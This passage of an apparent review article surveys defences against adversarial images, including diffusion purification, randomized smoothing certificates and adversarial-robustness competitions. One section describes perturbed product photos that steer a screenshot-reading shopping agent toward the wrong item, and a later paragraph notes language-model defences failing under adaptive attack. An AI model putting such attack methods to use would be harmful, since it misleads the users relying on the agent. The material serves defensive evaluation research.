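On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, TARO kept 88.3% accuracy under PGD with 20 noise draws, compared with 93.4% on unaltered images. But this attack approximated the gradient through the purification loop with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the whole loop, accuracy fell to 71.1%. A version of TARO that adds a model of adversarial perturbations, learned from examples, kept 87.5%.

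These figures are far above DiffPure's, as are those for AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same researchers, which scored 85.1% under the approximate attack and 85.5% under the full-loop one. There are reasons to doubt such high numbers. The full-loop test used only 128 images, so the standard error for the 71.1% is about four points. It also used AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found weaker than PGD against randomized purifiers. An attack through the whole loop should do better than one that approximates it, yet an older purifier, Score-Opt, scored 74.2% under the full-loop attack and only 65.0% under the approximate one. The full-loop attack was therefore probably weaker than it could have been. PGD through the whole loop would be a more convincing test.

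Early tests of a similar purifier, MimicDiffusion, greatly overstated its robustness. MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the backward process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to compute the derivative of a gradient, which standard software omits by default. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%. When Kassis and colleagues included the missing derivatives, accuracy fell to 25.8% with a majority vote over 128 purifications. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that attacks without these derivatives can greatly overstate the robustness of optimization-based purifiers. They found that TARO's accuracy barely changed when they removed a step that blocks some gradients.

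### Compression that invents detail

The idea that a purifier can protect a classifier by replacing detail also applies outside diffusion models. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested neural networks that compress and reconstruct images. Some are trained only to stay close to the original, and their reconstructions tend to look blurred. Others are also trained to produce realistic images, and they add plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree, where compression has removed it.

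Räber and colleagues put each network in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked the combination on ImageNet. The table gives each combination's accuracy under the most effective attack they tried on it, with less realistic and more realistic reconstruction.

| Compression network | ε = 4, less realistic | ε = 4, more realistic | ε = 16, less realistic | ε = 16, more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior / HiFiC | 1.0% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
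| CRDR | 16.3% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| MRIC | 26.7% | 39.0% | 2.9% | 6.4% |

More realistic reconstructions were consistently harder to attack. Räber and colleagues argue that this is not gradient masking and that realistic images are safer because classifiers work best on natural-looking input. However, they normally ran PGD for only 10 steps, while Li and colleagues used 200 on DiffPure. PGD was also the only attack they tried on MRIC. More steps might reduce the difference in robustness between more and less realistic reconstructions. At ε = 16, the largest budget in the NIPS contest, even the best network kept only 8% accuracy.

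### Protecting the screens that AI agents read

Diffusion purifiers also have a new use in protecting AI agents that decide what to click from a screenshot of a web page. Anyone who supplies a picture for the page can try to influence such an agent. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested this with an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The agent had to choose one of five products on a shop page, and the attacker altered the photograph of one of the wrong products. The perturbation budget was ε = 64, enough for people to notice the changes but still recognize the product.

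Lin and colleagues designed the perturbations to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply to pictures. With a diffusion purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of the attacked pages. The simpler methods were JPEG compression, added noise and reduced color depth. Among those that lowered accuracy on unaltered pages no more than the purifier did, the best result was 40.0%. The test used only 60 attacked pages, but the 95% confidence intervals, 77% to 93% and 28% to 52%, do not overlap.

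Existing purifiers needed modification to work on screenshots, because most shrink the input to the size the diffusion model was trained on, which makes small text unreadable. On questions about text in photographs, this lowered the agent's accuracy on unaltered images by 35.7 points. Lin and colleagues reduced the loss to 4.0 points by dividing each picture into overlapping tiles and purifying it at full size.

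The 85.0% result comes from an attacker who knew the agent's model and task but not the purifier. This is an oblivious attack, like those against which HGD had looked strong, and Lin and colleagues themselves list as a requirement that a defense resist attackers who know about it. They cite earlier research on agents in which JPEG compression reduced one attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%, but the rate rose to 53.3% when the attackers accounted for the compression.

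### Cost, and the comparison with adversarial training

DiffPure's long backward process makes it slow, and Nie and colleagues considered it unsuitable for real-time use. Much of that time is unnecessary. Li and colleagues replaced the 100 backward steps with one large step that adds no fresh noise. Accuracy under attack was 41.4%, compared with 41.2% for 100 steps that also add no fresh noise, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two points. Lin and colleagues cut the time to purify a photograph from 64 seconds to 1.4 by using four network evaluations instead of 200 steps. A majority vote multiplies the time by the number of purifications.

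An adversarially trained classifier needs no such extra computation once it is trained, and it is still more robust against the attacks it was trained for. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 from 2021 kept 65.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8, about 20 points more than DiffPure kept with the same type of network in the later tests. The gap should be wider for newer adversarially trained models.

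On ImageNet at ε = 4, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 40.9% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 and 44.4% with a WideResNet-50-2. Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34% for the same two models, on a sample of 100 images. Kassis and colleagues found 29.7% for the WideResNet with a majority vote. The adversarially trained classifiers in VanillaBench averaged 46.7% at the same budget.

Diffusion purifiers do better than adversarially trained models against types of attack that those models were not trained on. Nie and colleagues cite other researchers' 2021 results for a ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity attacks. It kept 49.0% accuracy against those attacks but only 4.8% against StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. In Nie and colleagues' own test, DiffPure kept 55.0% accuracy under StAdv. Their attack used the adjoint method, so DiffPure's true figure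 is probably lower.

DiffPure's results against L2 attacks have held up better. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, Nie and colleagues reported 78.6% robust accuracy. Du and colleagues, using exact gradients, measured 70.0% with one purification and 77.7% with 50. The 50-purification result roughly matches the 78.3% that Nie and colleagues reported for a classifier trained against L2 attacks, and DiffPure requires no training on attacks.

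## Can a denoiser come with a guarantee?

A denoiser can come with a guarantee if it is part of a method called randomized smoothing. For some images, this method proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. This gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, whereas the accuracy figures for DiffPure are upper bounds that a better attack could still lower. The guarantee covers only small perturbations, and the proof takes a lot of computation.

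### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the guarantee that researchers now use. Two earlier papers had proved weaker ones for the same method. The defender adds random noise to an image many times, runs each noisy copy through a classifier f, and returns the label with the most votes. The resulting smoothed classifier is

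g(x) = the label c for which P[f(x + η) = c] is highest

where η is Gaussian noise that shifts every color value independently, with standard deviation σ. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 corresponds to about 128 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every image whose L2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius. A is the label that f returns most often for noisy copies of x, and p_A is a lower bound on its probability. B is the runner-up, and p_B is an upper bound on its probability. A standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The radius grows when p_A rises or p_B falls, and it also grows with more noise if p_A and p_B stay the same.

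Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them by counting. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to measure its share of the vote. Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "ostrich". Allowing a 0.1% chance of error, the defender can conclude that p_A is at least 0.897. All other labels together then have a probability of at most 0.103, which serves as p_B. The certified radius is

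R = (0.5/2)(1.265 − (−1.265)) ≈ 0.63

The proof relies on a limit to how much an attacker can change the noisy copies. The copies form a cloud around the image, and an attacker who adds a perturbation δ to the image moves the whole cloud by δ. The overlap between the old and new clouds depends on the length of δ relative to σ. At σ = 0.5, the overlap is about 92% for a perturbation of length 0.1 and about 53% for one of length 0.63.

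Cohen and colleagues then asked which classifier would lose the most votes from such a move. With two labels, the worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ. For this classifier, the probability of label A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

In the ostrich example, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the probability of "ostrich" to Φ(1.265 − 1) ≈ 0.60, so "ostrich" is still the predicted class. The probability falls to one half only when the perturbation is as long as the certified radius. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from these probabilities alone.

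### Where the denoiser comes in

The theorem holds for any classifier f, but one trained on ordinary photographs rarely recognizes an image with this much noise, so the correct label rarely wins by a large margin. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) kept the ordinary classifier and put a denoiser D in front of it. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, so its vote is f(D(x + η)).

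Smoothing an ordinary ResNet-50 without a denoiser gave a provably stable, correct label for only 4% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. Adding a denoiser raised this to 33%. Salman and colleagues obtained 31% with a denoiser trained using other classifiers, without access to the ResNet-50's weights. They used the same approach to protect four commercial image-recognition services, including Google's and Amazon's.

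Their training method resembled HGD's. They first trained the denoiser to match pixels, then fine-tuned it so that the frozen classifier would give the denoised image the same label as the clean photograph. On CIFAR-10, they also had enough compute to train denoisers from scratch with the label-matching loss alone, which worked better than matching pixels.

Salman and colleagues cite HGD among the earlier defenses that tried to remove the attacker's perturbation. Their own denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender adds, and the defender knows exactly how that noise is distributed.

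Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the specially trained denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, which needed no further training. The defender picks the time t at which the model expects the right amount of noise:

α(t) = 1/(1 + s²)

Here s = 2σ is the noise level on the model's scale of −1 to 1. For σ = 0.5, s is 1 and α is 0.5.

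Carlini and colleagues ran the model only once per copy, whereas DiffPure runs it many times. A single step is much faster, and the classifier was also more accurate on the denoised images. They argue that the first step already has all the available information about the picture, and that each further step adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information.

### Why knowing the denoiser does not help an attacker

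HGD worked only if the denoiser undid the attacker's perturbation, so it failed once attackers computed gradients through it. Attackers can compute gradients through a smoothed system too, but no perturbation shorter than R will change the smoothed classifier's label, because the theorem holds for every direction, regardless of what the denoiser does to the perturbation.

If a denoiser often spoils the picture, the correct label wins fewer votes, and the certified radius shrinks or disappears. HGD's tests included no comparable sign of a poor denoiser. Purifying an image once with DiffPure also produces no vote count from which to calculate a radius.

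The attacker may know everything except the random noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes an attacker who has the model's architecture and weights but must choose the perturbation before the defender draws fresh noise. An attacker who knew the draws in advance could target those particular copies, and the count would no longer come from a fair sample.

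### How many images researchers can certify

A certified label is stable but can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The best recent ImageNet figures come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They noticed that one-step denoising sometimes estimates the noise incorrectly and returns an unusual-looking image. They searched for noise that made the classifier fail after denoising, then fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images.

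The second column of the table converts each radius r into the largest change an attacker could make to every color value at once. A 224 by 224 photograph has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388, so the change is 255 × r / 388 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| L2 radius r | Equal change to every value | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Salman and colleagues, 2020 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
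|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% | 33% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 37% | 14% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.99 | 29% | 6% | 38.1% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 1.31 | 19% | – | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 1.97 | 12% | – | 13.1% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 images, so their figures have standard errors of four to five percentage points. On the same benchmark, they list 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 3.0 for a fine-tuned version of the 2022 method, so their lead is less certain than it appears in the table.

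Each figure is for the noise level that worked best at that radius, and no single system achieves a whole column. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) show the trade-off in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by rerunning the 2022 method with 10,000 copies per image. With σ = 0.5, the method certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 but none at 2.0, because even a unanimous vote among 10,000 copies proves a radius of only about 1.6. With σ = 1.0, it certified 24.0% at radius 2.0 but only 47.8% at 0.5.

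Sun and colleagues choose the noise level separately for each image. Because an attacker might try to change that choice, they use a second smoothed classifier to make it, with its own certified radius. The guarantee covers only the smaller of the two radii. This system certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0, a compromise between the two fixed noise levels. Sun and colleagues also formalized their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

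### Small budgets

The radii are tiny compared with the perturbations allowed in the NIPS contest. At radius 0.5, an attacker can't change every color value by one unit, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. An attack that changes every value by 2, the budget at which Uesato and colleagues broke HGD, has an L2 length of 3.04, just outside the largest radius in the table. At ε = 4 the length is 6.1, and at ε = 16 it is 24.3.

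An L2 radius covers some changes that a small ε forbids. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single value by the full 255, or 100 values by about 25 each. But the certificates guarantee little against attacks spread across the whole picture at the budgets used in most of the tests on HGD.

### Accuracy, cost and the chance of error

The noise also makes the system worse at classifying unaltered photographs. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used labels 88.6% of them correctly on its own. Smoothing lowered this to 82.8%, 77.1% or 60.0%, depending on the noise level, while HGD had lowered its classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point.

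Another reason to read certified accuracy alongside accuracy on unaltered images is that, as *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out, a classifier that always returns the same label has an unlimited certified radius. If 90% of the images in a test set were of cats, a program that always answered "cat" would have 90% certified accuracy at every radius.

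Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on the same graphics processor. Returning a label without a radius is much faster. It took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the vote nearly even with a perturbation slightly shorter than R. The system will then often give no answer, although it will rarely give a wrong label.

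Park and colleagues reduce the computation by training a network to predict the result of the vote in one pass. They calculate the radius from the predicted vote share minus a safety margin. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the full method's. However, they set the margin using ordinary test images and assume that later inputs come from the same source, which is not true of images an attacker has chosen.

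Zargarbashi and colleagues allow for altered inputs when they set their margin, but their guarantee holds on average over many images rather than for each one. In their ImageNet test, they let the system approve a changed label for up to 5% of inputs. At a radius of 0.14, it certified 56.1% of images with 51 runs of the model per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% with 2,000 runs.

Even the full method has a small chance of error because it estimates the vote from a sample. Cohen and colleagues limited the chance of a false certificate to 0.1% per image, which could mean up to 50 false certificates in 50,000 attempts. Using more copies or a stricter limit can reduce this risk but not remove it.

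Some other certificates involve no chance. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a classifier whose outputs provably cannot change faster than its input does. In a two-class version whose label is the sign of a score f(x), no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| can change the label. The classifier needs neither noise nor a denoiser, but it has to be designed and trained for this property, so an organization can't add the guarantee to a classifier it already has.

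### Changes outside the radius

Neither kind of certificate covers a perturbation longer than its radius. An image may still be safe beyond R, since R is only a lower bound for most classifiers. For a linear classifier, though, some perturbation just beyond R always changes the label.

Many harmless-looking changes are far longer than 3. Moving a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same but changes most of its values, often by much more than two units each. Rotation and changes in lighting have similar effects. Researchers are developing separate certificates for these changes. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026), for example, certifies models against changes to a picture's content, with tests on photographs of faces. A defender would need to decide in advance which kinds of change to certify against, and an attacker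 could still use a different kind.

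## What can a competition show about a defense?

Two groups reduced HGD's accuracy to zero within months of its win in the NIPS 2017 contest. The organizers, Kurakin and colleagues, had never claimed that a high score would rule this out. They called a competition a "useful intermediate form of evaluation", less conclusive than a proof but more realistic than tests by the people who proposed the defense.

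An ordinary classifier is fairly easy to test because the images it will later classify come from the same source as the test images. A defense is harder to test because an attacker picks the images and may use a method that the designers never thought of. In a contest, independent teams write the attacks and have an incentive to make them work. Kurakin and colleagues also note that results are hard to compare across papers, because when a new attack beats someone else's defense, the attack may be strong or the researchers may have implemented the defense badly. Contest teams submit their own programs, which removes some of that doubt.

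HGD's record supports the argument for independent attackers. Liao and colleagues had tested it only with FGSM and iterated FGSM, and its accuracy stayed at or above 59%. In the contest, one team's attack reduced the accuracy of TSAIL's HGD entry to 11.8%. The organizers reported this figure next to the winning score and concluded only that practical systems may reach a "reasonable level of robustness" in the black-box case.

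### What the 2017 rules left out

Nobody in the 2017 contest could study a finished defense and then attack it, because all final entries were due on the same day and attackers could not query the defenses.

Attackers also had little reason to concentrate on the best defense. The organizers averaged each attack's results over 105 defenses, a figure obtained by dividing the winning attack's points by its score. Breaking one defense completely added slightly less than one percentage point to an attack's score, about as much as fooling every defense on one more image in a hundred. Defenses' scores were also averages, so one very effective attack hardly lowered them.

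Kurakin helped organize a different kind of contest the following year. In its proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) wrote that defending against unspecific transfer attacks is "much simpler" than resisting attacks made for a particular model. They compared the problem to cryptography, where the real test of a system is how well it withstands attacks designed against it.

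### CAAD 2018: one failure loses the image

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018 kept most of the 2017 format. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Dawn Song of UC Berkeley launched it with GeekPwn (2018), a Shanghai hacking contest that provided the $100,000 in prizes.

According to Xie and colleagues, who won the defense track, the organizers used an "all-or-nothing" rule. A defense got credit for an image only if it correctly labeled the versions made by all 48 attackers. In the notation of the 2017 scores, this is

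V(d) = (1 / N) · Σₖ minₐ [d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ]

V takes the minimum inside the sum, so it uses the most damaging attack for each image, while the worst-case score from 2017 uses the single attack that did the most damage over the whole dataset. Suppose ten attacks each fool a defense on a different ten of 100 images. The average and worst-case scores are both 90%, because each attack fools the defense on only ten images. But V is 0%, because every image has an attack that works.

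This rule comes closest to the definition of robust accuracy, since an image with even one successful perturbation is not safe. It heavily penalizes defenses that make occasional random errors. If a defense labels each attacked version correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 48 right only 62% of the time. Adding attackers can lower the score but never raise it, so results from contests of different sizes are not comparable.

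Accounts of the rules differ. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks and came third in defense, describe the format as identical to 2017's except for a larger perturbation budget and a tighter time limit. GeekPwn's announcement gives the rankings but no scoring formula. The scores fit the account by Xie and colleagues. Their entry scored 50.6%, the second-placed entry scored 40.8%, and the rest of the more than 20 entries scored below 10%. If scores were averages over attacks, results that low would have required nearly all the attacks to succeed on nearly all images. Yet single-step FGSM fooled TSAIL's 2017 defense on only 18.6% of development images at the 2018 budget.

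To show how much the rule mattered, Xie and colleagues applied it to the 2017 winner, TSAIL's defense, using that year's five best attacks on ImageNet photographs at ε = 32, the 2018 budget. The defense labeled 0.04% of the photographs correctly under all five attacks. It was mainly vulnerable to two of them, from Preferred Networks and from the fifth-placed attacker, toshi_k, and scored 13.4% without those two. This strengthens the suspicion that one of these two attacks caused its worst-case score of 11.8% in the 2017 contest, though the budget here was twice as large.

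An adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1% in the same test, and adding denoising filters throughout the network raised this to 49.5%. Both TSAIL's denoisers and this network were trained with perturbations of up to ε = 16, so the test budget was larger than either had been trained on. The attackers had no more access than in 2017, so a stricter score and a larger budget were enough to distinguish a defense that had learned to correct particular attacks from one with some robustness of its own.

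The winning entry in 2018 also kept some accuracy in a white-box test. Xie and colleagues ran targeted PGD on it at ε = 16 and measured 56.0% accuracy after 10 steps and 40.4% after 100. Their smaller network scored 55.7% and 45.5%, so which network was more accurate depended on the number of attack steps. HGD, in contrast, had kept no accuracy at ε = 2.

The time limit influenced the attacks, because programs had to process 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds, about five times as fast as in 2017, though on a better graphics processor. When Sharma and colleagues submitted the winning attack from 2017 with fewer steps, it came seventh in a development round. They then switched to a network trained in advance, which the limit hardly affected, as Preferred Networks had done in 2017. They doubled the network's output from ε = 16 to use the whole budget. Contest rules can therefore favor one type of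 attack for reasons that would not matter to a real attacker, who has no time limit.

### The Adversarial Vision Challenge: attackers may ask questions

In the NeurIPS 2018 contest, an attack could send the defense up to 1,000 images for each photograph and see the label returned for each one. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) describe how the contest went in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a report with the same title as the proposal. More than 350 people entered the defense track. The pictures were 64 by 64 pixels and came from 200 classes.

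There was no fixed perturbation budget. For each photograph Iₖ, the organizers found the smallest perturbation with which any of the five best attacks fooled the defense. They then took the median over the photographs:

score(d) = medianₖ minₐ ‖a(Iₖ, d) − Iₖ‖₂

Here a(Iₖ, d) is the adversarial image that attack a makes from Iₖ for defense d, and a higher score is better. As in CAAD 2018, only the most effective attack on each image counts. But the median doesn't measure how fragile the most fragile images are. If the smallest perturbations for five photographs had lengths 0, 0, 2, 2 and 2, the score would be 2, even though the defense had failed on two photographs without any attack.

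During the contest, new submissions faced the five best opponents so far, which the organizers updated in two development rounds. This gave attackers a reason to work on the strongest defenses, and it gave both sides more than three months to respond to each other. But the final defenses and attacks were due at the same time, so attackers could probe a rival's final defense only through their programs' queries.

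A thousand queries are far too few to estimate a gradient one pixel value at a time, even for pictures this small, so the leading attackers mostly started with substitute models. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who won the untargeted track, computed perturbations on a collection of their own networks and used each perturbation as a search direction. Their program queried the defense to find how far it had to move the image in each direction before the predicted label changed. It kept the shortest successful perturbation and shortened it further with small random moves.

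Queries passed through any preprocessing a defender had put in front of the classifier, so the measured distances included its effect. But most of the initial directions came from ordinary or adversarially trained networks, so a purifier that corrected those directions well could have looked more robust than it was. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl did allow for purification by concentrating on smooth, broad perturbations. They noted that the 2017 winners had used denoisers and random transformations, which tend to remove fine detail.

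Other rules made it hard to enter some kinds of purifier, though HGD would have been eligible. A defense had to return the same label every time for the same image, which excluded random resizing that chose a new size on each run. It also had 40 milliseconds per image, far too little for the 100 denoising steps that DiffPure later used.

All three of the best defenses relied on adversarial training. The winners used a version called TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe in detail. Training minimizes

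L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′))

where the maximum is over images x′ within the budget. The first term is the usual loss on the clean image x. The second measures how much an attacker can change the network's output, whether or not the output was correct, and a smaller λ gives it more weight. This moves the boundaries between classes away from the training images. Zhang and colleagues report that their entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% in average perturbation distance. In a separate white-box test of the method, it kept about 57% accuracy, compared with about 47% for the best of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues had examined.

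After the contest, the organizers took full access to the three winning defenses and attacked them with four gradient-based methods. Under these white-box attacks, the defenses kept their advantage over the baselines only "to a small extent". The winning attacks came much closer than the baseline attacks to what white-box attackers could do.

This kind of contest is expensive. With 100 attacks, 100 defenses, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image, a full comparison needs

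100 × 100 × 200 × 1,000 = 2 billion queries

At 40 milliseconds each, that would take about 925 days on one graphics processor. Brendel and colleagues reduced this to at most 82 days by starting with 10 images, dropping the weaker half of the entries, and repeating with more images. Amazon contributed $65,000 worth of computing.

### 2021: white-box attacks on known types of defense

Three co-authors of the HGD paper, Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and Jun Zhu, helped organize a white-box contest in 2021 for TSAIL and Alibaba. In *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) list image denoising among the defenses researchers had proposed, and write that most of those defenses had soon failed against stronger or adaptive attacks.

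Teams submitted only attacks. The organizers supplied 15 published defenses for the first stage and another 15, which they kept secret, for the second stage and the final. An attack program could compute at most 100 gradients per image through each model. Its score was the share of images misclassified, averaged over the models. The perturbation limit was ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 4 on ImageNet.

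The contest gave attacks white-box access but left little room for adaptation. Because the second set of models was secret, nobody could design an attack for one of them by hand, and the organizers encouraged "general" methods. They also chose only adversarially trained models, partly because these make no random choices and have usable gradients. That choice avoided the main difficulties in attacking purifiers, but it also meant that the contest provided no evidence about purifiers.

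More than 1,600 teams took part, yet the top six scored between 50.89% and 51.10%. The third-placed team's explanation was that, on a typical model, about half the images were easy to attack and about 40% were almost impossible, so the teams were competing over the remaining tenth. The winners used PGD with many restarts, started each run in a promising direction, and stopped computing gradients for images that seemed impossible to attack.

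The limit of 100 gradients was reasonable for such models, but it would have been too low for a diffusion purifier, since the strongest attacks on DiffPure used up to 4,000 gradients per image.

| Contest | What attackers could use | How defenses scored | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Public models, no queries | Average accuracy over 145 attacks | HGD with four classifiers |
| CAAD 2018 | Public models and published 2017 entries, no queries | Share of images correct under all 48 attacks | Adversarial training with denoising filters inside the network |
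| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | 1,000 queries per image, labels only | Median size of the smallest successful perturbation | Adversarial training (TRADES) |
| White-box contest, 2021 | Gradients and outputs of every model | No defense track; attacks scored by average error | PGD with restarts and better starting directions |

None of these contests gave attackers a purifier's weights and time to study them. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed a contest that would do so, with no end date and a rule that defenders publish their code and models before anyone attacked them. The organizers would release new defenses every few weeks and new attacks every week, and award the defense prize only to an entry that had survived for several months. Attackers could change images in any way, not just within a pixel budget, so human judges would have to decide what each attacked image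 showed.

### Checklists for a defense's own designers

Most defenses never enter a contest, so readers have to rely on the tests in the defense's own paper. Nicholas Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* tells designers to ask which attack could defeat their defense, and to show that every plausible candidate fails. Carlini regards a test that leaves this out as fundamentally flawed, even if it includes everything else he recommends. Designers can often make a fixed attack fail in thousands of ways without making the model safer, however powerful the attack is.

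The longer checklist that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published in 2019 adds tests that can reveal a faulty attack. For example, iterative attacks should do better than single-step ones, and an attacker who may change the image without limit should always succeed. The checklist also includes publishing code and trained models, so that others can try attacks the designers missed.

HGD's original tests would have failed the most important item on the checklist, because no attack took the denoiser into account. But a checklist's value also depends on how well people carry it out. ME-Net's designers ran adaptive attacks and still overestimated their defense. Designers know their own defense best, but they may stop looking for weaknesses once their attacks fail, a problem contests are meant to solve.

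### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the defense's designer doesn't choose the attacks. Two are versions of APGD with different losses, the third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs. As under the CAAD 2018 rule, an image counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails.

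The second loss protects against a common numerical fault. Yunrui Yu and Xitong Gao, who came second in the 2021 contest, found that the gradient of the usual loss often vanished. If the correct label's logit is more than about 100 above the others, the probabilities of the wrong labels round to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and so does the gradient. Yu and Gao divided all the logits by the lead of the correct label, z_y − max z_j, before computing the loss. This sets the lead to 1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient remains useful. AutoAttack's second loss also uses ratios of logit differences, so scaling up the logits does not weaken it.

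The RobustBench leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper introducing it, reports that AutoAttack gave lower accuracy than the original publication for almost every defense in a large study. A single fixed test could encourage people to design defenses that defeat only that test, so the maintainers also accept adaptive attack results from outside researchers.

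The main leaderboard's rules also restrict the models. A model must have usable gradients, return the same output each time, and contain no optimization loop. JPEG compression fails the first condition, DiffPure the second, and TARO the third. HGD meets all three, and Zhou and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that AutoAttack can expose its weakness. But most later purifiers are ineligible for the main leaderboard, and an AutoAttack score reported elsewhere can be far too high, as Lee and Kim found with DiffPure.

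Results for adversarially trained models are much more stable across attacks. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022), whose attack was also entered in the 2021 contest, reports on a large CIFAR-10 network that kept 66.75% accuracy under PGD and 65.88% under AutoAttack. The paper's own attack lowered this to 65.78% with less than a tenth of AutoAttack's forward passes. These three results differ by less than one point, whereas switching from an oblivious attack to PGD on the whole system changed HGD's accuracy by 75 points.

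Accuracy on the leaderboard has improved slowly. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44%, for the network by Mądry and colleagues, to 71% over about six years. The 44% is close to what Mądry and colleagues originally reported. Many of the best models are very large, and industrial laboratories trained them with a great deal of computing power. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, likewise put the best result at barely above 70%, while classifiers reached nearly 100% on unaltered images. On ImageNet at ε = 4, the leaderboard models in Bunzel's 2026 comparison still averaged below 50%.

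### Can a program do the adapting?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defenses they attacked. On this view, a defense that fails AutoAttack needs no further testing, but if it passes, a person still needs to examine how it works and look for a way around it.

The same problem appears outside image classification. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that language-model defenses that had been tested on fixed sets of attacks also failed against adaptive attackers.

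Researchers have begun to test whether AI can take over the work of evaluating defenses. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which a language model must write attacks on published image defenses without help, and is scored on how far it lowers each defense's accuracy. According to the paper, the task should be hard but achievable, and a system that could solve it would be producing research-quality results.

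A successful agent would read each defense and design an attack for it instead of running the same procedure every time, so it would not quite contradict Tramèr and colleagues. Contest organizers with a hundred entries cannot find a skilled person to spend weeks on each one, but they could run an agent on all of them. People would still need to attack any defense that survived, at least until there was evidence that agents rarely miss what people find.

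### Do contests mislead?

The main evidence that competition rankings can mislead comes from 2017. TSAIL ranked first by average score and Rafael Moraes 24th, although Moraes's entry kept more than four times as much accuracy as TSAIL's when each faced its most damaging attack. Someone who saw only the ranking would have chosen the wrong defense for a system that determined attackers might target. In 2018, Sharma and colleagues still described TSAIL's guided denoiser as robust to existing transfer attacks, based on the contest, in the same paper that reported a 100% attack success rate against it.

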